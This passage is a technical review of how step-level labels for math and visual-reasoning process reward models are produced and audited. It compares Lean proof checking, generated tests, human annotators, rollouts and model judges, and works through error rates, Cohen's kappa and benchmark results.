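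The written argument does seem to justify step 5, though. Each round removes two numbers, and the rounds can continue until at most 512 are left. The gap in the argument is in step 6, which counts the square roots of the products instead of the pairs. The pairs {2, 18} and {3, 12} have no number in common, but both multiply to 36, so they have the same square root and step 6 could count them as one. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the four commercial models tested on the benchmark, both placed the first error at step 6. The "incorrect" label on step 5 is probably a false alarm, with the true first error in step 6.

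In another benchmark proof, a labelling rule causes a false alarm. The proof has 19 steps and stops before it reaches its conclusion. The rule puts the negative label for an incomplete proof on the last step, which in this case introduces the letter S for a sum. A reward model trained on such labels may learn to detect unfinished arguments, but the labels also mark a harmless definition as incorrect.

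### Two audits of LeanPRM's labels

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 audit their labels twice, both times using proofs from before they removed the formalisation classes.

In the audit of whole proofs, Opus 5 read 100 proofs without seeing the labels and named the first incorrect step, if it found one. It gave a usable answer for 99. Of the 52 proofs labelled correct, it disputed one. Of the 47 labelled incorrect, it found an error in 27 and none in the other 20.

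In the audit of single steps, Opus 5 checked 30 flagged steps from each of six classes. It received the problem and the earlier steps, which it had to assume were correct, and judged whether each flagged step was both true and adequately justified.

| Class of the first error | Type | Judged sound | Share of incorrect proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewrite direction | Formalisation | 28 of 30 | 2.7% |
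| Theorem misapplication | Formalisation | 26 of 30 | 9.2% |
| Other | Formalisation | 26 of 30 | 9.5% |
| Automation misuse | Formalisation | 23 of 30 | 13.4% |
| Unjustified assumption | Mathematical | 13 of 30 | 21.3% |
| Invalid inequality bound | Mathematical | 13 of 30 | 11.3% |

The top four rows support the researchers' decision to discard those classes. The bottom two rows are more worrying because the researchers kept those proofs. Opus 5 judged 26 of the 60 steps sound, or 43%, though with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 56%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that most of these steps were correct, but their Lean lines failed for formal reasons and the second model call then misclassified them as mathematical errors.

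The two classes make up about half of the incorrect proofs that remain. Nobody audited the other four mathematical classes. If they are similar, the step labeled as the first error is sound in around 1,800 of the 4,264 incorrect proofs in LeanPRM, or about four in ten. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say in their limitations section that "some borderline steps" may still have the wrong label, which would understate the problem.

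The labels are better at separating good proofs from bad ones than at finding the first mistake. If we weight the classes by their shares and again assume that the unaudited ones are similar, the step audit implies that about 57% of all flagged steps were sound. The proof audit found no error in 43% of the proofs labeled incorrect. The two figures can differ because Opus 5 could mark an error at any step in the proof audit, so a proof may contain an error somewhere other than at the flagged step.

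The judge was a model, and it can be wrong too. Opus 5 has a balanced accuracy of 81.8% on IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded olympiad proofs. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Suppose Opus 5 were equally reliable in the step audit. If it accepts a share $a$ of bad steps and rejects a share $b$ of sound ones, and $S$ is the true share of sound steps, then

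$$0.43 = S(1-b) + (1-S)\,a.$$

With an error rate of 18% in each direction, $S$ is 40%, close to the raw figure. If all the errors were accepted bad steps, $a$ would be 36% and $S$ only 11%. If they were all rejected sound steps, $S$ would be 68%.

The wording of the step audit's prompt makes the low figure less likely. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues call both audits blind, but they told the judge in the step audit that a proof checker had flagged the step as the first incorrect one. That would tend to make a judge more suspicious, and Opus 5 still accepted 43% of the steps. Opus 5 comes from the same company as the models that wrote the proofs, so it may miss some of the same errors they do. A few dozen steps marked by mathematicians would be better evidence than either audit.

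### How many "incorrect" labels are true

The value of a negative label depends on how common errors are, as well as on the checker. Let $e$ be the share of steps that are really wrong. Let $p$ be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong steps that the checker marks correct, and let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, the share of sound steps that it marks incorrect. True "incorrect" labels make up $e(1-p)$ of all steps, and false ones make up $(1-e)f$. The share of "incorrect" labels that are true is therefore

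$$\frac{e(1-p)}{e(1-p) + (1-e)f}.$$

Take a checker that misses 20% of wrong steps and flags 5% of sound ones, and give it 1,000 steps.

| Steps that are really wrong | Wrong steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | "Incorrect" labels that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |

Every row uses the same checker. When errors are rare, most of its negative labels are false because there are many more sound steps that it can flag by mistake. In the last row, catching every wrong step would raise the share of negative labels that are correct only from 25% to 29%. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 40%.

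Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues expect their pipeline to supervise stronger verifiers as stronger models write longer and harder proofs. But a stronger model makes fewer mistakes on the same theorems, so a larger share of its "incorrect" labels will be false unless the theorems get harder or the checker flags fewer sound steps. LeanPRM's hard theorems therefore help, although harder theorems may also be harder to write in Lean.

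Balancing the training data raises the share of wrong labels. In the middle row, 20 wrong steps pass and 45 sound steps fail, so 6.5% of all labels are wrong. If a researcher samples this data so that half of the labels are "incorrect", as Kamoi and colleagues do, about 36% of the "incorrect" labels and 2% of the "correct" ones are wrong, or 19% of the balanced data. There is still good reason to balance, since a reward model that rarely sees an error may learn to approve everything. But a checker's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the labels after balancing.

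### Programs that miss errors and proof checkers that invent them

These examples suggest that running code mostly produces false passes, while checking proofs mostly produces false alarms. Some published numbers allow a rough test of this hypothesis.

The audit of whole proofs can be used to estimate both error rates for LeanPRM. Before the researchers removed the formalisation classes, the pool had 6,370 proofs labelled correct and 6,637 labelled incorrect. If the audit's proportions hold for the whole pool, about 2,820 of the proofs labelled incorrect were sound and about 120 of those labelled correct were not. The false-alarm rate is then about 31% of sound proofs and the false-pass rate about 3% of unsound ones, though the 3% is based on a single disputed proof.

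The figures for PropTest's generated tests on visual programs are nearly the mirror image, and VeryTrace falls in between.

| Checker | What it judges | False-pass rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropTest | A program's final answer | At least 86% | 4% to 8% |
| VeryTrace, on grade-school problems | A whole solution | 9.7% | 11.4% |
| LeanPRM, before filtering by class | A whole proof | About 3% | About 31% |

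The comparison is crude because the three rows differ in task and in what was judged. But the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large for these differences alone to explain, and the hypothesis looks right for these two methods.

Whether a checker misses errors or invents them probably depends more on its default verdict than on whether it runs code or proves statements. PropTest accepts an answer unless a test fails, so it misses errors that nobody thought to test for. Lean rejects a step unless it can complete the proof, which means that even a correct step is rejected if the writer failed to express it in Lean. Code can also reject by default. For example, a check that requires an exact match with the claimed value flags harmless rounding, which FoVer's reward models also tend to penalise.

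LeanPRM's low false-pass rate also depends on starting from theorems already stated in Lean. When a model has to formalise the problem as well as the solution, a proof checker can, without any error message, produce false passes like the one about Simon's age.

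## How the labels compare with human annotation and other label sources

To measure how often a checker passes wrong steps or flags correct ones, researchers need labels they trust more than the checker's. These usually come from human annotators, but annotators disagree about steps, especially on hard problems. Rollouts and model judges can label steps without annotators, but each method introduces its own errors.

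### Instructions for human annotators

Uesato and colleagues showed each annotator a grade-school problem, the reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first step with a "major mistake". A step qualified if it stated something incorrect, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. The second condition also covers steps that state nothing incorrect. For example, it should lead an annotator to mark the choice of n = 1 in the LeanPRM proof about divisors, even though Lean accepted that step.

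Only 21 of 91 candidates qualified as annotators, which required finding the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions on which three of the researchers had agreed. The researchers later dropped four of the 21 for agreeing with other annotators less than 75% of the time. Even so, in one published example, an annotator marked a solution wrong because of a blank line before the final answer, though the researchers would have accepted it.

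*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger annotation effort at OpenAI, released as PRM800K. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems, and labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The paper defines "neutral" in two ways. In the main text, a neutral step is ambiguous, for example because it is subtly misleading or is a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify but makes no progress. A positive step meets the same three criteria and does make progress, and any other step is negative. By the appendix's definition, the remark that two of the discounted shirts would cost \$80 is neutral, while a misleading step is probably negative. Anyone who trains on PRM800K has to decide whether to count neutral steps as correct.

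Lightman and colleagues showed labelers the final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method. Each labeler first had to agree with the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions, which is a lenient threshold. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 test problems into each later round and removed labelers whose work got worse. They collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Without the test questions and the steps that labelers couldn't finish, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remain.

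Human labeling is expensive, so Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions for labeling that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current PRM. In a simulation where a large PRM stood in for the labelers, this kind of selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Because of this selection, only about 14% of the solutions in PRM800K are correct, although 73% of the steps are. The dataset also probably contains few solutions like the one about Tyrion's masks, where a wrong step leads to the right answer.

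The simulation also allowed a fair comparison of step labels and outcome labels, because small reward models could be trained on the same solutions with either kind of label. The models trained on step labels chose better solutions at every training set size. Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the smaller amount of step data in that earlier work.

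### How often annotators agree

After removing the four unreliable annotators, Uesato and colleagues found that two annotators picked the same first mistake 92% of the time. On a separate set of solutions, all with correct final answers, two annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether a solution contained any mistake. This is much weaker agreement than the 92%, even though the percentages are close.

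The difference lies in how much agreement one would expect by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement two annotators would reach by assigning labels at random, each keeping their own overall share of positive labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.915 for the first mistake, because two people picking steps at random seldom pick the same one. For the yes-or-no question it was only 0.34. That implies a chance agreement of about 80%, which two annotators would reach if each approved 89% of the solutions at random. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer often has a fairly clear mistake, while mistakes in a solution with a right answer can be more subtle.

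Even highly qualified annotators can be unsure or disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. *ProcessBench* used annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise who had passed an examination. They still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined, until three had given the same verdict. The researchers discarded solutions that never received three matching verdicts, and the overall discard rate was about 30%.

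| Problems | First three experts agreed, solution has an error | First three experts agreed, solution is correct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The table covers only the solutions kept in the benchmark. Overall, the first three experts were unanimous on 66% of them. If we count the discarded 30% as disagreements, the figure falls to about 46%.

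ProcessBench therefore tests only solutions on which experts could agree. A reward model that does well on it may do worse on contested solutions, though the correct labels for those are also less clear. Human labels are still the best standard for most steps, but a checker that disagrees with one annotator on a hard problem isn't necessarily wrong.

### SVIP's 83% agreement

Gao and colleagues report that SVIP's annotations had "an 83% similarity with manually annotated data". The figure comes without a definition of similarity, the number of annotators, separate results for the three labels, or the agreement expected by chance. The paper's introduction describes an overlap between the samples that SVIP annotated and those that people selected, which may be a different measurement. The comparison used filtered data, so unfiltered labels may match human ones less often.

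Suppose that 83% is the share of steps with matching labels, and that SVIP and the annotators each mark 85% of steps positive. Then

$$p_e = 0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.83 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.33.$$

In a sample of 200 steps, SVIP would mark 30 negative, and the annotators would agree on only 13 of them. A program that marked every step positive would match the annotators 85% of the time, more often than SVIP would, but it would never find an error.

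The assumed 85% matters a great deal, as other values show:

| Steps that each side marks positive | Agreement by chance | Kappa if 83% of labels match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.66 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.60 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.06 |

Indirect evidence suggests that SVIP's logic and attribute labels are closer to the top of this table. The better of Gao and colleagues' two trained reward models matched the logic labels in their test set 61.0% of the time and the attribute labels 58.9% of the time. If 85% of those labels were positive, a model could have matched 85% of them by always answering "positive". A larger share of the relevance labels may be positive, since most generated programs run without crashing. In that case, the relevance labels could raise the average agreement without showing that SVIP finds errors in reasoning or perception.

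*PRO-Step* (2026) shows that average agreement can conceal large differences between types of step. Its PRM is for systems that search for documents before they answer a question, and QwQ-32B produced its training labels. When the research team labelled 50 of the solutions by hand, they agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps, almost the same figure as SVIP's. A second audit, by a frontier model, found a kappa of 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The researchers attribute the last figure to how subjective it is to judge whether a thought adds useful information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of their audit, but they are the main concern for SVIP.

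### Human labels for visual steps

*VisualPRM* (2025) introduced VisualProcessBench, a benchmark with independent human labels for steps in visual reasoning. Five vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote solutions to questions from five existing benchmarks. Annotators with at least a university degree saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the solution, and marked every step positive, negative or neutral. They kept marking steps after the first error, so a model tested on the benchmark has to find all the wrong steps.

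According to *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), the benchmark has 26,950 step labels on 2,866 solutions. That is more than nine steps per solution, against fewer than three in SVIP's data. The best of the four PRMs tested in that paper had an F1 of 62.2 over all non-neutral steps, so finding errors in visual reasoning is still hard even for models built to do it.

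SVIP cannot label these solutions because they were never programs. A more direct test would have several annotators label a random sample of SVIP's own steps, separately for relevance, logic and attribute. A few hundred steps would probably be enough to replace the 83% with figures readers could interpret.

### Rollout labelling

*Math-Shepherd* popularised rollout labelling, which needs neither annotators nor a checker. If $c_i$ of the $K$ continuations from step $i$ reach the known answer, the step gets either a soft label, which is a fraction, or a hard label, which is 0 or 1:

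$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{c_i}{K}, \qquad y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_i \geq 1, \\ 0 & \text{if } c_i = 0. \end{cases}$$

This version of the hard label comes from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, where Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba used $K = 8$. The earlier cinema solution, which gives 225 sold seats instead of 215, shows what can go wrong. The counts below are invented.

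| Step | Claim | Continuations that reach \$1,161 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 seats | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 225 sold seats | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | \$2,025 in takings | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | \$1,215 for the cinema | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Two continuations from step 2 corrected the bad subtraction, so step 2 gets a positive hard label even though it is wrong. The first negative label falls on step 3, where the multiplication is correct.

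If each continuation from a wrong step recovers with probability $q$, at least one of eight recovers with probability $1 - (1-q)^8$. Even a 10% recovery rate gives the step a false pass 57% of the time.

Hard problems cause the opposite error, a negative label on a sound step. If each of eight continuations from a sound step has only a 10% chance of reaching the answer, all eight fail 43% of the time. A stronger model would solve more of these problems and so mislabel fewer sound steps, but it would also recover from more mistakes, so more wrong steps would get positive labels.

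Requiring more than one successful continuation can reduce false passes. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of stricter thresholds on 3 million training samples, and the reward models got worse as the threshold rose, presumably because the added false alarms did more harm than the false passes had done.

Rollouts also need a lot of computing, since the model has to generate eight continuations for each step. If the 3 million samples had six steps each, labelling them would take about 144 million continuations. Kamoi and colleagues instead used Z3 to check each logic step, without any continuations.

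### Model judges

A model judge can label steps without a known answer or eight continuations per step. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from their own team, as the judge. They also ran it on ProcessBench, which directly measures how well it labels.

| Problems | Erroneous solutions where it found the first error | Correct solutions it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.8% | 96.9% |
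| MATH | 46.3% | 93.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7% | 92.6% |
| Omni-MATH | 36.6% | 90.9% |

The judge rarely rejected a correct solution, but on the hardest problems it failed to locate the first error nearly two-thirds of the time. Most of its labeling mistakes are therefore flawed solutions passed as correct or first errors marked at the wrong step, and these become more common as the problems get harder.

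Other judges do much better. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had an average F1 score of 61.2 over the four sets of problems, and OpenAI's o1-mini had 87.9. In 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models, which scored between 79.8 and 84.9. These models are unlikely to be worse at mathematics than o1-mini, so their lower scores probably come from different prompts or a stricter definition of an error. Comparing program-checked labels with the judges of 2024 understates what judges can now do.

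### Rollouts, judges and people compared

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each source. The first four score columns show F1 on each part of ProcessBench, and the fifth shows their average. The last column shows average accuracy on seven problem sets when the reward model chose among eight solutions.

| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
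|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (their own data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Training on human labels gave the best average F1 with the smallest dataset. But the human-labeled dataset, PRM800K, has different problems and solutions from the others, so the labels may not explain the whole lead. Only the second and third rows isolate the effect of the labels, because both use the same 860,000 solutions. In that comparison, the judge's labels gave better results on hard problems, while the rollout labels did better on grade-school ones. The rollout-trained model accepted only 54.4% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, against 95.4%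 for the judge-trained model, which fits the expectation that rollouts mark correct steps as wrong when a problem is hard.

The best-of-8 column almost reverses the order. The conflict is limited because best-of-8 checks only final answers, and rollout labels measure how likely a solution is to reach a correct one. The differences are also small, and none of the four reward models beat a majority vote, which was right 66.2% of the time.

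The label sources differ more clearly on solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on 521 such solutions from ProcessBench. Averaged over the four sets, the model trained on PRM800K found the error 38.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data. A model can hardly learn to reject such a step from rollout labels, since the solution still went on to reach the answer.

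Combining label sources can make up for much of this. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions for which the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step. This filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, and training on them gave roughly the same ProcessBench score as training on the full set with the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger filtered collection, reached an average F1 of 73.5, compared with 56.5 for the model trained on PRM800K and 61.2 for the judge that had helped to label its data. Human labels were the best per sample in these experiments, but a large, filtered set of automatic labels produced a better model overall.

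### True steps without a justification

Label sources sometimes disagree because they apply different standards. Suppose a solution states, without proof, that $n^5 - n$ is divisible by 30 for every whole number $n$, and then uses this correctly. One source may label the step correct because the claim is true, while another may label it incorrect because the solution doesn't prove it.

In ProcessBench, a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, so an annotator would probably accept a step that is true but unjustified. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out that their own labels can differ, since such a step may count as an unjustified assumption if its Lean line can't establish the claim. This could affect many labels, because unjustified assumptions are the most common class in LeanPRM and account for about a third of its incorrect proofs.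 Some of those assumptions are also false, so the difference in standards matters for only part of that third.

Other instructions make the label depend on how hard the step is to check. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects besides mathematics, requires a "GOOD" step to be verifiable from common knowledge, simple calculations or a quick reference, so a true step that takes extensive effort to verify is "BAD". The appendix of *Let's Verify Step by Step* likewise allows only computations that are easy to verify. Two careful labelers could give the claim about $n^5 - n$ different labels, because a number theorist would check it in seconds and many other readers would need longer.

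Comparing LeanPRM's labels with human ones would therefore count some labels as wrong even though they are correct by LeanPRM's own standard. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give this mismatch as one reason a verifier trained on PRM800K did better than theirs on ProcessBench.

### Cost, coverage and typical errors

The costs below are for labelling existing solutions, except for checkers, which usually need a model to write each solution in code or logic.

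| Source | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Trained annotators, with three to five experts per solution for ProcessBench | Any step that an annotator can follow | Missing or disputing subtle errors, especially on hard problems and in solutions with a right answer |
| Rollouts | Often eight model calls per step | Problems with a known final answer | Passing a wrong step when a continuation recovers, and flagging sound steps on hard problems |
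| Model judge | Model calls to read and assess each solution | Any written step | Passing errors that the judge can't detect, or putting them at the wrong step |
| Checker | Little computing for the check itself, plus model calls to write the code or proof | Steps that a model can express in code or logic | Passing errors that no test covers (generated tests), or flagging sound steps with a faulty formal version (proof assistants) |

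## What reward models learn from program-checked labels

A reward model trained on checked steps can learn to recognise errors, but it can also learn patterns specific to the checker. Lean, for example, rejects sound steps that misname a theorem. A model can score well on labels from the same pipeline in either case, so results on human labels and on unrelated tasks are more informative.

### SVIP-Reward's three scores

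Gao and colleagues built SVIP-Reward from two open vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and the smaller InternVL-2.5-2B. They replaced the final layer, which normally chooses the next word, with a scoring head, a small output layer that scores a step for relevance, logic and attribute.

Gao and colleagues also added an attention layer with three heads, called TriAtt-CoT. Each head learns how much weight to give different parts of the input when combining their information. With three heads, the logic score could depend mostly on words such as "more than", while the attribute score depended on the part of the picture that shows the mugs. The training uses a contrastive loss, which generally makes a model's internal representations more alike for examples with the same label and less alike for examples with different labels. They give no equations for the layer or the loss, so it is unclear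 whether each head serves one label.

The table compares SVIP-Reward with Qwen2-VL-7B before training and after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. It also includes GPT-4o and IXC-2.5-Reward, a reward model for images and text. The first four score columns show how often each model matched the labels in SVIP-Test.

| Model | Relevance | Logic | Attribute | Average | VLRewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
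| Qwen2-VL-7B, untrained | 73.8 | 50.2 | 47.3 | 57.1 | 28.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 81.5 | 55.9 | 52.7 | 63.4 | 55.4 |
| SVIP-Reward (Qwen2-VL-7B) | 92.3 | 61.0 | 58.9 | 70.7 | 68.0 |
| SVIP-Reward (InternVL-2.5-2B) | 87.0 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.2 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward-7B | 89.4 | 60.1 | 53.6 | 67.7 | 65.8 |

SVIP training raised the average score by 13.6 points, and relevance improved the most. The relevance label records only whether the code ran, which a reader can often guess when a sentence describes no result. Attribute labels, which cover misread pictures, remained the hardest to predict at 58.9%. IXC-2.5-Reward came within three points of SVIP-Reward's average without any SVIP training.

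SVIP-Test comes from the same pipeline as the training data, so learning to approve steps like the one with the wrong triangle side would raise a model's accuracy on SVIP-Test.

VLRewardBench is independent of SVIP. Models must pick the better of two responses about an image, so guessing would score about 50%. The model's score rose from 28.3% to 68.0%, but more than half of that rise only brought it up to the level of guessing. Still, SVIP-Reward finished slightly ahead of GPT-4o, a good result for a 7-billion-parameter model. On MJ-Bench, which tests judges of generated images, its score rose only from 72.3 to 73.7.

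### Which parts of SVIP helped

Gao and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Version | SVIP-Test | VLRewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.7 | 68.0 |
| Plain linear layer instead of three-part attention | 67.2 | 55.4 |
| One combined label instead of three | 66.8 | 55.2 |
| Code and raw values instead of sentences | 63.1 | 51.3 |
| No programs: the untrained model splits the task and assigns scores | 61.8 | 42.9 |

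The last row is the closest SVIP comes to comparing program-checked labels with a model judge's labels, but the judge was weak. GPT-4o mini, which wrote SVIP's programs, would have been a fairer choice.

The version with a plain linear layer looks like the ordinary fine-tuning in the previous table, and the two have the same VLRewardBench score. Their SVIP-Test scores, however, are 67.2 and 63.4, with no explanation for the gap, so differences of three or four points on SVIP-Test may mean little.

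In another experiment, Gao and colleagues trained InternVL-2.5-2B on each type of label separately. The model's VLRewardBench score rose from 35.1 to 44.9 with relevance labels, 46.5 with logic labels and 43.7 with attribute labels. With all three, it rose to 56.3. They conclude that logic labels matter most, but the gain from relevance labels is more surprising. VLRewardBench contains no programs, so it's hard to see why learning which blocks crashed would help so much. Perhaps any practice at scoring answers helps a model that starts below chance. Training on randomly shuffled labels would show how much of the gain comes from such practice.

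### Visual reasoning with SVIP-Reward

Gao and colleagues also used SVIP-Reward to improve other models' answers. In reinforcement learning, it supplied rewards on about 263,000 examples of image captioning and question answering. At inference, the vision-language model generated four candidates for each step, and SVIP-Reward chose one. The table shows Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on MMMU (college-level questions with images) and MathVista (visual mathematics problems).

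| Reward model | MMMU, reinforcement learning | MMMU, inference | MathVista, reinforcement learning | MathVista, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 54.1 | 59.3 | 58.2 |
| Untrained Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.9 | 59.1 | 59.4 | 59.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.7 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 59.2 |
| SVIP-Reward | 61.8 | 61.3 | 60.6 | 61.6 |

The two MMMU scores in the top row differ by 4.4 points, though they should match because both come from the same model without a reward model. The two baselines for InternVL-2.5-2B also differ, at 59.4 and 40.9, so the prompts or settings were probably different. The size of the claimed gain therefore depends on the baseline. SVIP-Reward's MMMU score at inference is 7.2 points above its own baseline but only 2.8 above the other. The untrained reward model is a safer comparison, and SVIP-Reward beats it by about two points on MMMU in both settings.

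Part of the gain at inference may also come from another model, which breaks ties. SVIP-Reward outputs three yes-or-no labels, so a step can get only eight ratings. The selection rule ranks candidates by their number of positive labels, then by relevance, logic and attribute in that order. If two candidates have identical labels, a vision-language model chooses between them. Such ties are probably common among four candidates for the same step.

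### From formal proofs to English sentences

Kamoi and colleagues tested FoVer almost entirely on material unlike its training data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on logic formulas and Isabelle proofs, then used the trained models to score English solutions from ProcessBench, where people had marked the first error.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability (as a percentage) that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scoring gives 50, and perfect ranking gives 100.

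| Reward model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 70.0 | 67.4 | 68.3 | 63.9 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with FoVer | 81.2 | 76.4 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 75.5 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with FoVer | 86.6 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 85.8 |

FoVer's results are strong evidence that training on formal steps can improve a model's judgment of steps written in English. Its word problems are at grade-school level, yet the gains on Omni-MATH's olympiad problems are about as large as those on GSM8K.

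Earlier researchers had found that training models to write symbolic proofs did little for their general reasoning. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that a reward model transfers better because its output is always "correct" or "incorrect", whatever notation the step uses, so training on Isabelle is less likely to disturb how the model writes English. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) bounds a FoVer-type model's test error using the distance between the training and test steps. Isabelle lines and English sentences barely overlap, so the bound is probably too loose to explain the transfer.

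One FoVer example shows the transfer on a scheduling puzzle. Sarah was at the office from 11am to 2pm, and the question is when she could have gone to an art show. A solution wrongly concludes that she went between 11am and 2pm. Llama gives this step a score of 0.94 before FoVer training and 0.06 after it.

Another example shows that FoVer training can also lower the score of a step with a harmless rounding. The problem asks for the integer $x$ that satisfies $3/5 < x/7 < 7/9$. The step correctly finds that $x$ lies between 4.2 and 245/45, but rounds 245/45 to 5.44. The rounding doesn't affect the answer, which is 5. Llama scores the step at 1.00 before FoVer training and 0.68 after. That is still above one half, but if solutions are ranked by their lowest step score, a flawed solution with no score below 0.70 would rank above this one.

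### Smaller gains in best-of-7

FoVer's gains were much smaller when the reward model chose among seven solutions. With Llama, average accuracy rose from 48.9% to 50.6% on two logic benchmarks and from 53.0% to 54.7% on four mathematics benchmarks. With Qwen, it rose from 54.2% to 56.6% on logic and from 64.8% to 66.2% on mathematics. Llama's accuracy on MATH fell by 0.8 points, a difference of only two problems out of 250.

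A reward model can affect the result only when the seven solutions include both right and wrong answers. Suppose all seven are right on half the problems and all seven are wrong on a third. The reward model's choice then matters only on the remaining sixth, so choosing correctly on 60% of those problems instead of 50% raises total accuracy by only 1.7 points.

The gain also shrinks as the base model gets better. The following averages cover the same five benchmarks for each model.

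| Base model | Untrained | With FoVer | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 80.8% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.8% | 82.1% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 86.5% | 87.2% | 5% |

A better model may already detect most of the errors that FoVer's simple formal problems can teach. If so, current models would need harder formal problems rather than more simple ones. The amount of data seems to matter less, since training on 10,000 steps worked about as well as training on all 40,000.

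Kamoi and colleagues also trained Llama on each half of the data separately. The version trained only on Isabelle proofs reached 90.4% on GSM8K, and the version trained only on logic puzzles reached 46.0% on LogicNLI, a logic benchmark written in English. The version trained on both halves scored lower on these benchmarks, at 88.4% and 41.2%, but did better on three tasks that resemble neither half.

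### FoVer against human and rollout labels

Kamoi and colleagues compared their models with earlier PRMs on six tasks that none of the training data covers. In two of them, the question is whether one sentence follows from another. The others are non-mathematical exam questions and three kinds of puzzle, such as tracking objects as people swap them. The figures below are averages of the published best-of-7 results over all six tasks.

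| Base family | Reward model | Source of step labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained | None | 62.4% |
| | RLHFlow, Mistral data | Rollouts | 63.9% |
| | RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | Rollouts | 65.1% |
| | FoVer | Z3 and Isabelle | 67.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Untrained | None | 64.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 62.7% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Skywork-PRM | Rollouts | 62.7% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and a model judge | 63.7% |
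| | FoVer | Z3 and Isabelle | 64.9% |

FoVer has the best average in both families, but the models differ in more than their labels, so this doesn't show that Z3 and Isabelle label steps better than people do. The PRM trained on PRM800K starts from a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, as its name indicates, and may have been worse at other tasks before training on step labels. The models also trained on different problems. Even so, the PRM800K model did better than FoVer on the exam questions, by 62.0% to 60.4%.

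### How LeanPRM rewards a verifier

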